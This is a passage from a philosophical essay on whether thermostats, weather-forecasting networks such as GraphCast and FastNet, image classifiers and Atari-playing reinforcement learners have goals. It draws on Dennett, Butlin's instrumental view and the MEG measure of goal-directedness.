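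Dennett considers a thermostat a slightly better candidate for having beliefs than a lectern. He grants it about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, but calls it a "degenerate" case. Its connection to the world is so slight that the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in it is specifically about heat. Dennett then imagines engineers giving it an eye that can spot shivering occupants, some facts about geography and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, the device becomes harder to move to another job, and its states become easier to describe as being about the temperature of a room. Dennett sees "no magic moment" at which a mere mechanism becomes a system that represents the world.

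Dennett argues that whether a thermostat has desires does not depend on who is looking, even though an engineer can predict an ordinary one perfectly well without mentioning them. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics. They would still miss something if they did not see that many other movements could have placed the same order for 500 shares, with the same effect on the market. The intentional stance picks out that pattern, which exists however much physics the observer knows.

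Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, turns this idea into a condition that excludes thermostats. Bennett argues that attributing beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. An animal may dig, climb or wait in ambush, and these episodes may share only that each is likely to bring it food. But if a sea creature waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, that rule covers every episode, and attributing a desire adds nothing. A thermostat is like the sea creature because it closes a switch whenever its sensor is cold.

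The computer scientist John McCarthy did not want so firm a boundary. His *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) argues that ascribing wants to machines is sometimes correct "if done conservatively". Dennett's gradual scale and Bennett's condition nevertheless lead to the same practical question of what we learn by ascribing a desire to a weather network.

### What "it wants an accurate forecast" predicts

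When a storm will strike either place A or place B, GraphCast forecasts a weak storm at each. Someone told only that GraphCast wants an accurate forecast could not predict this, because a human forecaster with that desire might draw one storm at full strength and attach a warning about its position. To predict the two weak storms, we have to say that GraphCast wants a low squared error. As with the lectern, we choose that desire only to fit what we already know, in this case how engineers trained the model.

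The older AIFS sometimes forecast negative rainfall, which is a harder test because the two descriptions disagree about it. Real rainfall is never below zero, so replacing a negative forecast with zero always lowers the squared error. A rational system that wanted a low squared error and knew that rainfall cannot be negative would never forecast a negative amount. The design description explains these forecasts better, because gradient descent produced an imperfect approximation and nothing in the older network stopped its small errors from taking a forecast below zero.

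Someone who attributes the desire to the weather network can explain the negative rainfall as a lapse, since no agent is perfectly rational and Dennett agrees that the strategy must allow for lapses. When a friend misses a train after misreading the timetable, we still say the friend wanted to catch it, because that desire helps us predict much else, such as the taxi, the phone call and the search for a later train. But once we have explained the negative rainfall as a lapse, it is hard to name anything else the network does that we could predict from the desire but not from its training history.

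Attributing a desire to the network helps someone who knows nothing about its training. If they assume it wants an accurate forecast, they can infer that its map for tomorrow will probably be close to the actual weather. But they could infer the same thing from knowing that engineers built it to forecast the weather. Dennett calls this kind of reasoning the design stance, and his own example is predicting that an alarm clock will ring at the time it was set for.

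Bennett's condition helps to explain why attributing a desire to the network adds so little. The network's forecasts vary greatly, and describing what unites them may require physics or meteorology. It may even be useful to say that some of its internal states represent a low-pressure system over Ireland. But forecasts are its only kind of output, so it never chooses between forecasting and doing something else. Attributing desires to a system becomes informative when it can reach the same end by different means, or when a change in what it wants would change what it does with the same information.

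This argument could fail for a different weather network. If a network requested extra satellite images when it was uncertain, and stopped once they no longer improved its forecasts, attributing a desire for accuracy to it would connect several kinds of behaviour. The conclusion about GraphCast and the AIFS depends on what they do. Researchers have since developed formal versions of Dennett's idea that quantify such comparisons.

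### Thin goals and living systems

Some philosophers attribute goals to thermostats, but only in a weak sense of the word. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) suggests that a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as, say, 60 degrees Fahrenheit and has the goal that it be 70. He calls such states "generalized propositional attitudes". Like beliefs and desires, they have content and help explain behaviour, but they do not require a mind.

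This is a reasonable way to talk about thermostats, because the device has separate parts for the two states. A dial sets the target, a sensor measures the present temperature, and the difference between them operates the switch. Okasha mentions this kind of comparison as one way an inner representation can produce goal-directed behaviour, although the philosopher Fred Dretske would also require the system to have acquired the arrangement through learning.

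Under Chalmers's framework, a goal is harder to find in a weather network than in a thermostat. Chalmers stresses that knowing what a system represents is not enough, since it could represent an earthquake as something that has happened or as something to bring about. GraphCast's layers may represent a storm over Ireland, but the network uses that representation to make a forecast, and nothing in it acts to produce the storm. To have accuracy as a goal, the network would need a state that represents accuracy, or at least one that functions like the thermostat's dial. The loss function served that purpose, but only during training and outside the network.

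Even the thermostat has a goal only in a weak sense. Suppose an electrician mistakenly wires the switch to an air conditioner. When the room is too cold, the thermostat closes the switch, the room gets colder, and the switch stays closed. A rat in a comparable position could learn to stop. Okasha describes the psychologist Anthony Dickinson's criterion that an animal's action is goal-directed only if it is sensitive to the causal connection between the action and its result. Okasha finds this too demanding as a general requirement for animals, but it does distinguish a rat from a device that corrects errors in one fixed way.

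Defenders of organismic views think that goals come from life, not from the kind of regulation a thermostat performs or from a rat's ability to learn. In their view, a system has goals of its own only if it must keep itself going. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, start from the fact that living things constantly use energy to rebuild the parts that keep them alive. The heart ought to pump because the liver, lungs and the rest of the body depend on its pumping, and the heart depends on them in turn. They extend the idea to behaviour, where habits support one another and together make up a way of life that can succeed or break down.

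This view deals well with Bedau's marble. Nothing goes wrong for the marble if it never reaches the bottom of the bowl, or for a thermostat if the house stays cold. The people in the house suffer, and they repair the thermostat. But a bacterium that fails to find food will fall apart. The view therefore explains why a failure can be the system's own and not just a disappointment to an observer, which the feedback account does not fully explain.

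Barandiaran and Rama also set out three minimal requirements for goal-directed behaviour. The system must begin an action in relation to a goal, adjust it or change strategy when something interferes, and end it appropriately, for instance by recognising success or giving up. GraphCast meets none of them. An operator starts the forecast, new observations of the weather don't alter it, and it stops after a set number of steps however good the result is. GraphCast also doesn't maintain its own weights or hardware.

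However, self-maintenance seems too strong a requirement for every kind of goal. The torpedo in the 1943 essay destroys itself when it succeeds, and it has no stake in the outcome, but it is still useful to tell a sailor trying to escape it that it is after the ship. Control and flexibility matter more than whether a machine is alive when the question is what it will do. The organismic view is more persuasive about whether anything can go well or badly for the machine itself.

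### Cheap desires and welfare

If thermostats have desires, and a being's life goes better when it gets what it wants, then heating a room might benefit the thermostat. Few people accept this, but it is not obvious which step to reject. The conclusion is also odd because turning the dial down to the room's current temperature would satisfy the thermostat's desire as surely as heating the room, while using much less energy.

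In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the problem while arguing that more complex systems can have beliefs and desires. Their main examples are language agents, which combine a language model with written records of observations, plans and aims. In one experiment, a language agent in a simulated town aimed to hold a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and added their suggestions to its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that nearly all the theories they consider allow such a system to have both beliefs and desires.

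The simplest theories are too permissive. They say a system has beliefs and desires if we *can* interpret it as having them, so thermometers might qualify. Dennett and others reply that the interpretation must also explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. The party planner passes this test because the aim of holding a party connects many conversations that would otherwise seem unrelated. A thermometer fails, and the AIFS appears to fail too, judging by its rainfall forecasts.

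Other theories of desire are harder to keep from applying to weather networks. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for whom desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. If we count an input as a belief and a forecast as an act, GraphCast comes close to desiring accuracy, since its forecast would tend to be accurate if its input matched the real weather. One could deny that producing a forecast is an action. But the example shows that someone who accepts a very undemanding theory of desire will need another reason to exclude weather networks from moral consideration.

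Many people would say that the missing requirement is sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Sentience might be required for desire itself, as in the hedonic theory that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe, on which wanting something involves being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. A thermostat that feels nothing would then have no desires. Alternatively, the thermostat might have desires, but satisfying them would not benefit it because it has no experiences.

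Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject both. Against the hedonic theory, they argue that someone could be moved to act from duty without taking any pleasure in it, and that we could know that aliens have desires without knowing whether they are conscious. They also hold that a language agent's wellbeing does not depend on consciousness. But they say that although growing may be good for a plant, it doesn't follow that the plant has wellbeing. They admit that their case for language agents is not conclusive, but argue that the uncertainty should still change how people treat such systems. The same uncertainty gives much less reason to worry about GraphCast, which does not pursue an end by varied means, as the party planner does, and shows no known sign of feeling.

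## An image classifier, an Atari player and whether training history gives a system goals

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that behaviour is action only when thought governs it, and that thought can govern behaviour only in a system that has learned. On his view, a thermostat does not act, because its designer fixed its response to a cold room before it was installed. If he is right, we can't tell whether a machine has goals just by watching it, because two machines that behave alike may have different histories.

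This view is more promising for weather networks than the feedback account, because GraphCast has learned, even though it can't correct its errors while it forecasts.

### Dretske's conditions and the image classifier

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, breaks Dretske's theory into three conditions. An output is an action if:

1. The system has internal states of some type that correlate with a feature of its surroundings.
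2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in a state of this type.
3. It learns to do so partly because of the correlation.

For example, a bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at a pellet while exploring, finds that it tastes good, and starts to peck whenever the state recurs. The state comes to cause pecking because it occurs when red pellets are in view. Dretske would say the bird now thinks there are red pellets in front of it, and that this thought makes it peck.

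The scarlet gilia, a plant, changes the colour of its flowers at the height of summer, so something inside it must correlate with the season. Dretske argued that neither the plant nor a thermostat acts, because evolution connected the plant's internal state to the colour change, much as an engineer connects a thermostat's sensor to its switch. Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should make a system an agent when evolution and design do not. Butlin suggests that an agent needs some independence from the information that went into making it, and otherwise accepts Dretske's point.

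Dretske had another reason for stressing learning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates with marine bacteria. Tiny magnets inside them pull them down towards sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. Dretske proposed that a creature's states are definitely about the more distant thing, here the lack of oxygen, only if the creature can learn new ways of detecting it. He later required learning only for states whose content explains behaviour.

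AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, meets all three conditions. It learned through supervised learning to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, it gave a probability to every category, and the training program then adjusted its weights to make the correct label more probable. Suppose a pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas. Because of this correlation, training preserves weights that turn the pattern into the answer "panda". On Dretske's theory, AlexNet therefore acts when it labels a panda.

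Butlin takes this as evidence that the conditions are too weak, because AlexNet classifies pictures but doesn't seem to pursue anything. Someone could instead accept that AlexNet is an agent. GraphCast would then be one too, because its internal states correlate with the weather and training linked them to its outputs for that reason. To resist this conclusion, Butlin needs to find a difference between AlexNet and more plausible agents beyond our first impressions.

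### How the Atari player learns from later rewards

Butlin finds the difference in DQN, a system that learned to play Atari 2600 video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced it. DQN takes in the last four greyscale screen images it has sampled and outputs a number for each move the game allows, such as firing or going left. Each number is an estimate of the total reward that will follow the move, with later rewards counting for less. DQN usually makes the move with the highest number, but during training it sometimes moves at random, which lets it discover what other moves lead to.

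After each move, DQN receives a reward based on the change in the score, along with the next screen. The training program uses these to calculate the temporal-difference error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the old estimate for making move a in situation s. R is the immediate reward, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best move in the new situation, s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A positive error means the move turned out better than expected, so the program raises its estimate.

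A made-up game shows how credit passes back to earlier moves. A submarine faces left while an enemy approaches from the right. The player can collect a coin for 1 point, which ends the game, or turn round for no points and then shoot the enemy for 10. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program adds half of each error to the old estimate.

The first time the player turns and shoots, turning has an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0, so its estimate stays at 0. Shooting has an error of 10, which raises its estimate to 5. The second time, turning leads to a situation with an estimated value of 5, so turning has an error of 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, and its estimate rises to 2.25. The estimate for collecting the coin can never exceed 1, so the player now chooses to turn, although turning has never scored a point. With more practice, the estimate for turning approaches 9.

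DQN does the same with a neural network in place of a table of estimates. Mnih and colleagues show its estimates during a few seconds of the submarine game Seaquest. The highest estimate jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as DQN's torpedo was about to hit it, and fell back once the enemy was gone. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that a later version outperformed earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of 49 games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, DQN learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball could knock out bricks from behind.

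DQN's training program uses gradient descent to lower the square of the temporal-difference error, so DQN, like GraphCast, learns by reducing a squared error. The two networks differ in their targets, the values that the program compares with their outputs. As Mnih and colleagues point out, targets in supervised learning are fixed before learning begins, while DQN's targets depend on the network's own weights. DQN's targets also depend on what happened after it moved, which is how information about a move's effects gets into the weights.

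### The instrumental view

Butlin turns this difference into a theory called the instrumental view. On this view, an agent must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning. The process must also be sensitive to instrumental value, which means that information about how outputs change later inputs influences it, and that it works to increase some form of feedback over whole episodes of interaction with an environment.

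The learning clause excludes a robot that engineers have programmed to cross a particular maze, because the robot didn't learn its turns, even though each one makes the next possible. The clause also excludes a program that plans its moves using a complete model supplied by a programmer.

The clause about instrumental value excludes AlexNet. Its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, and its training method would not account for such an effect if there were one. Training GraphCast on single six-hour forecasts is similar, because the next example comes from the weather record regardless of what GraphCast just forecast.

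DQN satisfies both clauses, and so do reinforcement learners that work differently. R-Max learns what each move leads to and looks several moves ahead before choosing. Monte Carlo control records how much reward followed each move in many complete games and favours the moves with the best averages. It never represents which situation a move leads to, but the effects of its moves still shape what it learns. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that systems which search ahead with a model of their environment may even act for reasons.

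Engineers often freeze a reinforcement learner's weights once it plays well enough. On the instrumental view, it is still an agent, because its moves still result from the right kind of learning. So on this view GraphCast lacks goals because of how it learned, whereas on the feedback account it lacks them because its weights are frozen.

The view is less convincing on a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit. A system must find out which of several slot machines pays best, but playing a machine never changes the situation it faces next. Butlin says such systems are generally not agents, because they have no effects on later inputs to exploit. But a goal can require just one well-chosen act, with no preparatory steps. A person who tried every machine and then stayed with the one that paid best would clearly be after money.

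Pulling a lever causes the gambling system's payout, whereas GraphCast's training forecasts have no influence on the recorded weather and affect only the result of a comparison with it. Because of this difference, we can count the gambling system as pursuing payouts without counting GraphCast as pursuing low error, even though training also preserved whatever improved GraphCast's score. We can draw this distinction without Butlin's requirement of longer sequences, but it then depends on whether training favoured outputs for what they caused beyond their own score.

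### Functions without goals

Even if AlexNet has no goals, its training may still have given it a function. Many philosophers of biology explain a body part's function by its history. On this view, hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of this theory value it for explaining malfunction. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did. Functions can also be lost, as with a penguin's flippers, which descend from wings but no longer have the function of flight.

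The philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whichever of its effects explains why it is there. This definition is too broad, because a leak in a gas hose may persist by overcoming anyone who comes to repair it, yet poisoning people is not the leak's function. To avoid such cases, Butlin follows Nicholas Shea, who names particular processes that create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback.

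Training a neural network resembles natural selection in that weights with good effects on the output persist, while the training program changes the others. The weights in AlexNet that respond to pandas therefore have the function of helping to label pandas. If some of GraphCast's weights track a low-pressure system, their function is to contribute to an accurate forecast, and they malfunction when they make the forecast worse.

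Butlin holds that a system needs more than functions to have goals. A function belongs to a feature of the system, such as a group of weights, and explains why that feature exists, whereas a goal belongs to the whole system and explains its outputs by what they tend to bring about. AlexNet outputs "panda" because it has received a picture of a panda and training has linked such pictures to that label. The effects of that output play no part in the explanation. The Atari player, by contrast, turns its submarine round because turning tends to lead to a successful shot.

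This fits the sense of "goal" that makes the question about weather networks interesting, but it leaves some doubt about DQN's goal. During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every gain in score with a reward of 1, so that one setting would suit games with very different scoring systems. A ten-point hit therefore counted the same as a one-point hit. If training history fixes DQN's goal, that goal is to increase the score often rather than to reach a high score, even though its designers judged it by the score.

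Butlin's test is also easier to pass than the maze test that psychologists use to tell goals from habits. If a programmer changed the game so that turning round no longer led to a shot, a frozen DQN might keep turning, like a rat that keeps running to where the water used to be. Butlin says his account does not try to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit in this sense. A system that passes his test may therefore still pursue its goal inflexibly, so GraphCast's failure isn't due to an unusually high standard of intelligence.

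### A supervised copy and a replica without a past

A network that learns to copy an agent is an awkward case for the instrumental view. DQN's behaviour is a mapping from screens to moves, so engineers can record both and train a second network on them by supervised learning. The second network may then play as DQN does, although it never received a reward for scoring points.

Atari-playing networks have been copied into other networks. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) trained one DQN for each of ten Atari games, froze it and let it play. They stored the game screens and the DQN's estimates of each move's value, then trained student networks to match its preferences among moves. The DQNs played all the games in the training data, so the students' own moves never affected the data they learned from.

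Students a quarter of the size of their teachers scored higher than the teachers on average, and students with about a fifteenth as many parameters did roughly as well as the teachers. The smallest students, at 4% of the teachers' size, reached 84% of their scores. The test games started from positions that expert human players had reached, so a student could not succeed just by memorising a sequence of moves from the start of the game.

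Butlin holds that a copy of this kind is not an agent. DQN's learning process was itself sensitive to what moves led to, but in the copy's case that sensitivity matters only because it helped produce the training data. Calling the copy's moves instrumental is just an interpretation of the function it learned.

Butlin's verdict that the student has no goals is a serious problem for the theory. Someone playing against the student would predict its moves the same way they would predict the teacher's, by asking which moves lead to points, so Dennett's intentional stance would treat the two alike. The analogy with biology also counts against the verdict. A newborn animal's heart has the function of pumping because of what its ancestors' hearts did, even though its own pumping hasn't yet affected any animal's reproduction. If functions can pass to new hearts in this way, it is not obvious why goals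 can't pass from a teacher to a student trained to copy the teacher's moves.

Butlin could answer that the student inherits only the teacher's moves and not the process that selected them. But even if goals can pass through training data, GraphCast wouldn't acquire any this way. The atmosphere has no goals, so the weather record contains no moves that an agent chose for their later effects. The human writing on which language models train does contain such moves.

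The swampman thought experiment is a more extreme test, in which a perfect replica of a living adult forms in a swamp by chance. It walks, talks and reaches for food, but it has never learned anything. Butlin accepts that it would not immediately be an agent, a conclusion many people find absurd. The computer version is a random number generator that happens to produce DQN's exact weights. That network would dig tunnels in Breakout as well as DQN does, but on the instrumental view it would have no goals.

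Butlin isn't alone in accepting such consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who explain what thoughts are about by appeal to functions generally agree that two physical replicas can differ in what their mental states refer to. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske, proposes that engineers could load a machine with internal states "destined" to acquire representational properties later. This would soften the verdict, because a replica might soon become an agent as it dealt with its surroundings, without having to relearn everything.

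Butlin's main argument for using training history is that theories based on what happens at the moment of acting struggle to separate AlexNet from DQN. Neither network reasons much before producing an output, yet they produce their outputs for very different reasons. History also explains why a bad move by DQN is a failure and not just an event, while a network whose weights were set at random can't fail because it was never supposed to do anything.

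These are good reasons to care about history when asking whether a machine is subject to standards of its own, but they matter much less when predicting what it will do. Chance replicas are too unlikely to worry about, but supervised copies are easy to make and useful, and the student plays to win about as effectively as its teacher. A system's training is still valuable evidence about which outputs it favours and why, and that evidence has to include where the training data came from.

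### Weather networks that train on their own forecasts

Under the instrumental view, the answer is clear for a weather network trained only on single six-hour forecasts. But engineers fine-tune many weather networks, including GraphCast and the AIFS, on rollouts, so training adjusts the weights that produced earlier forecasts in response to errors in later ones. Butlin does not discuss this case, so the conclusions that follow are an extension of the view and not Butlin's own.

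*Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (Daub, Dunstan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute trained their network, FastNet. They first trained it on single six-hour steps, then fine-tuned a version with grid points about 100 kilometres apart on rollouts that grew from two steps to twelve, or three days. The loss was the squared error averaged over every step of the rollout.

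The researchers tracked the error in temperature about 1.5 kilometres above sea level. Longer rollouts in training generally lowered the error of long-range forecasts and slightly raised the error at six hours, although the first increase in length lowered the six-hour error too. With more than five additional steps, the 24-hour forecasts also began to get worse. After about seven steps in total, the forecasts kept getting blurrier without becoming more accurate at long range, so the researchers used the seven-step version. Its advantage over the Met Office's physics-based model was generally greatest at about two days, close to the length of its longest training rollout.

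So fine-tuning made FastNet's first forecast a little worse and its later forecasts better. This looks like the submarine giving up a coin to get a shot. We can check whether the two cases are the same using a model with a single weight, a.

Suppose that every forecast starts at noon, when the temperature is x degrees above average. Six hours later it is 0.9x above average, and after twelve hours 0.5x, taking the mean over many days. The model multiplies its input by a, so its first forecast is ax. It then multiplies that forecast by a again, so its second forecast is a²x. Leaving out the day-to-day scatter, which no value of a can remove, the squared errors are

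(a − 0.9)²x² and (a² − 0.5)²x²

If training scores only the first forecast, the best value of a is 0.9. The first forecast is then right on average, but the second is 0.81x, which is much too warm when x is positive. If training scores both forecasts, the sum of the errors is lowest where 2a³ = 0.9, which gives a ≈ 0.766. The first forecast is then too cool, but the second is much closer to the truth.

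There are two reasons for the change. The same weight is used for both forecasts, and the second needs a smaller multiplier because the temperature falls faster in the second six hours. The first forecast is also the input to the second, so a cooler first forecast makes the second cooler.

Engineers can separate these effects by having the training program treat the first forecast as a fixed input when it calculates how changing the weight a would affect the second error. The weight still has to suit both steps, but the program no longer adjusts the first forecast to improve the second. In this model, training then settles at a ≈ 0.795.

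| Training | Value of a | First squared error | Second squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the first forecast only | 0.9 | 0 | 0.096x² |
| Scores both, with the first treated as a fixed input | 0.795 | 0.011x² | 0.017x² |
| Scores both, and adjusts the first to help the second | 0.766 | 0.018x² | 0.008x² |

Measured this way, sharing the weight accounts for nearly four-fifths of the fall in a. With separate weights for the two steps, neither forecast would have to get worse to improve the other. The first weight could be 0.9 and the second about 0.56, and both forecasts would be right on average. FastNet also applies the same weights at every step, so its slightly worse six-hour forecasts are not enough to show that training selected them for their later use.

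The remaining effect is real, though. Suppose engineers fixed the second multiplier at 0.9 and trained only the first. The first forecast with the lowest total error would be about 0.746x, not the correct 0.9x. The two steps don't share a weight here, so forecasting a lower temperature in the first step reduces the total error only because the second step uses that forecast as its input.

*Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (List, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes the same separation in much larger networks, comparing one-step training with both kinds of rollout training on several physical systems. The full version gave the most accurate networks, but the version that does not pass later errors back through earlier outputs came close. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from training on the network's own imperfect outputs instead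 of clean data. *Neuroll* (2026) trains a hair-simulation network with the full version by default because it "lets a later frame's loss inform an earlier prediction".

### Whether this is instrumental behaviour

The case for saying yes draws on Butlin's own argument that a language model can't produce one output for the sake of later ones unless its outputs affected its inputs during training and it has a way to evaluate whole sequences. Rollout training meets the first requirement, and its loss evaluates whole sequences, at least during training. The part of the adjustment that goes from 0.795 to 0.766 also has the right kind of explanation, since training made the first forecast cooler because that led to a better forecast later.

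Rollout training still gives the network the correct output at every step, as in any supervised learning, while DQN has to find out which actions work. This difference doesn't settle whether training gives the network goals. Neither clause of the instrumental view requires the correct output to be withheld, and rollout training can move a forecast away from the correct output the network was given.

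More importantly, the network can't alter the weather record. Whatever it forecasts for six o'clock, the recorded temperature at midnight is the same. When DQN fires a torpedo, by contrast, the enemy disappears and the rest of the game changes. In a rollout, a weather network's forecasts change only its own later inputs, so training can teach it to give itself more useful inputs but not to make the weather easier to forecast.

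The "environment" in the rollout is therefore the model itself, plus a few lines of code that feed its output back. Whether this counts as an environment depends on what we treat as the system. It could be the network that makes one six-hour step, in which case the rest of the rollout is outside the system and responds to its outputs. But if we treat the program that makes the whole ten-day forecast as the system, every step is internal and the program interacts with nothing. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference, so the same physical process might contain an agent under one description and not under another.

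Butlin's treatment of translation programs favours the wider boundary. Some of these programs compare several possible continuations before choosing a sentence. Butlin denies that this makes them agents, because each output is a whole sentence and the program does not select it for its effects on future inputs. A ten-day forecast is similar if we treat it as one output. The comparison is imperfect, because forecasters also use the individual steps, and a slightly worse six-hour forecast matters to someone who needs to know about this evening's weather.

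The wider boundary is better because the instrumental view is meant to identify systems that learn to get something from their surroundings. But even on the narrow boundary, rollout training could give FastNet only the very limited goal of producing outputs from which its next step can forecast well, over the roughly two days that training covered.

FastNet would not pursue even that goal flexibly. Its inputs describe the weather, the terrain and the time, but don't indicate whether another step will follow. Rollout training has given it a disposition to adjust each forecast in a way that helps the next one, and it makes the same adjustment when an operator wants only a six-hour forecast and there is no next one. In that case, the one-weight model still outputs 0.766x, although 0.9x would be correct.

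## A simulated mouse and the measurement of goal-directedness

Most criteria for goals give a yes or a no, which is awkward for a network like FastNet, whose rollout training gives it at most a very slight goal. Dennett's intentional stance allows for degrees, because ascribing a desire to a system can improve our predictions a little or a lot. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this idea with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular outcome, minus how well we would do by guessing at random.

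### How to score a mouse

A simulated mouse starts in the middle of a grid, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and it moves left or right. MacDermott and colleagues first draw a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. The cheese's position influences the mouse's move, and the move influences whether the mouse gets the cheese. They treat the move as a possible decision and getting the cheese as its possible aim, scored +1 if the mouse succeeds and −1 if it fails.

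They then need a prediction of what a cheese-seeking mouse would do. A perfect one would always reach the cheese, but a prediction that allowed no mistakes would rule out any mouse that slipped once. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the mouse could have, and for each level they predict the most random behaviour that achieves it. This builds in the goal and as little else as possible. For a single choice, the prediction is what they call a soft-optimal policy:

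P(d | s) = exp(β U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β U(d′, s))

Here s is the cheese's position, d is a move, U(d, s) is the expected value of that move, and the sum runs over all the available moves. The number β stands for how rational the mouse is. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it chooses the better move more and more reliably. The score is

MEG = max over β of E[ln P(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of available moves and E is the average over what the mouse actually does. The first logarithm is 0 when the prediction was certain and correct, and falls further below 0 the less likely the prediction made the actual move. The second is what random guessing would earn.

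Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best fit is β = ln 2, which gives the correct move a probability of 2/(2 + ½), or 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½, or −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves.

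Doubling the value of the cheese leaves the score unchanged, because half the old β then fits equally well. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because the score measures how unlikely the mouse's record is to be an accident, but note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests its measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The player starts in the top left corner and earns 10 points for reaching the top right. The top squares between these corners are a cliff, where the player loses 10 points, and wind sometimes blows the player upwards. As the share of random moves rose from 10% to 90%, players' measured goal-directedness towards earning points fell from 2.4 to almost zero.

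The researchers then made the task easier by adding goal squares. The best player's score fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four, because success is weaker evidence of pursuing a goal when many routes succeed. When the program searched for the goal that best fitted the player's behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The player always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one described its behaviour better.

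### A forecaster with a barometer

A made-up forecaster shows what the measure of MacDermott and colleagues implies for weather forecasting, which they do not discuss. Each morning the forecaster reads a barometer that points to "rain" or "dry", and announces that as the forecast. The barometer is right 80% of the time, whichever way it points.

The forecaster scores 0 for goal-directedness toward any kind of weather. Its forecasts don't affect the weather, so assuming that it wants rain doesn't help us predict what it will announce. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for any outcome it cannot affect.

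We can instead ask whether the forecaster aims to match its forecast to the weather, counting a match as +1 and a mismatch as −1. When the barometer points to rain, announcing rain has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and announcing dry weather has −0.6. Repeating the barometer is always the single best choice, and the forecaster always does so, so it gets the maximum score of ln 2, or about 0.69.

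The mouse that reached the cheese 80% of the time scored only 0.19 because it sometimes went the wrong way despite having the cheese's location. The forecaster is also right 80% of the time, but it makes the best possible use of the information it has.

So the same simple rule has either no goal-directedness or the maximum possible, depending on which variable we choose, and both calculations are correct. The forecaster affects whether its forecast matches the weather only because the forecast is one of the two things being compared, just as a stopped clock affects whether its hands match the time.

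The higher score, 0.69, shows that the forecasts make good use of the evidence, since a forecaster that announced rain every day would score 0 for matching the weather if the barometer pointed each way equally often. It doesn't show that the forecaster makes its forecasts in order to be right, and the rule "repeat the barometer" predicts them just as well.

We can also change the score without changing the forecaster. If we add "snow" and "hail" to the possible forecasts, and they are never the best choice, the score doubles to ln 4, or about 1.39. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score depends on how finely the modeller divides up the possibilities. They also warn against measuring a system against its own outputs, because any system that always gives the same output for the same input then gets the top score, as long as the modeller allows a wide enough range of goals. The forecaster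 that always announces rain gets the top score for the "goal" of announcing rain, and GraphCast would get it for the goal of producing exactly the forecasts it produces.

MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of how much evidence of goal-directedness a chosen set of variables provides. A low score might only mean that the modeller left out the variable that matters.

### Every behaviour maximises something

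The problem with outputs is an example of a general objection that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made to a well-known argument that any sufficiently capable AI system will pursue goals. The argument relies on theorems in decision theory, which show that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Someone who would pay to swap tea for coffee, coffee for juice and juice for tea has inconsistent preferences, and could go round in circles, losing money at every step.

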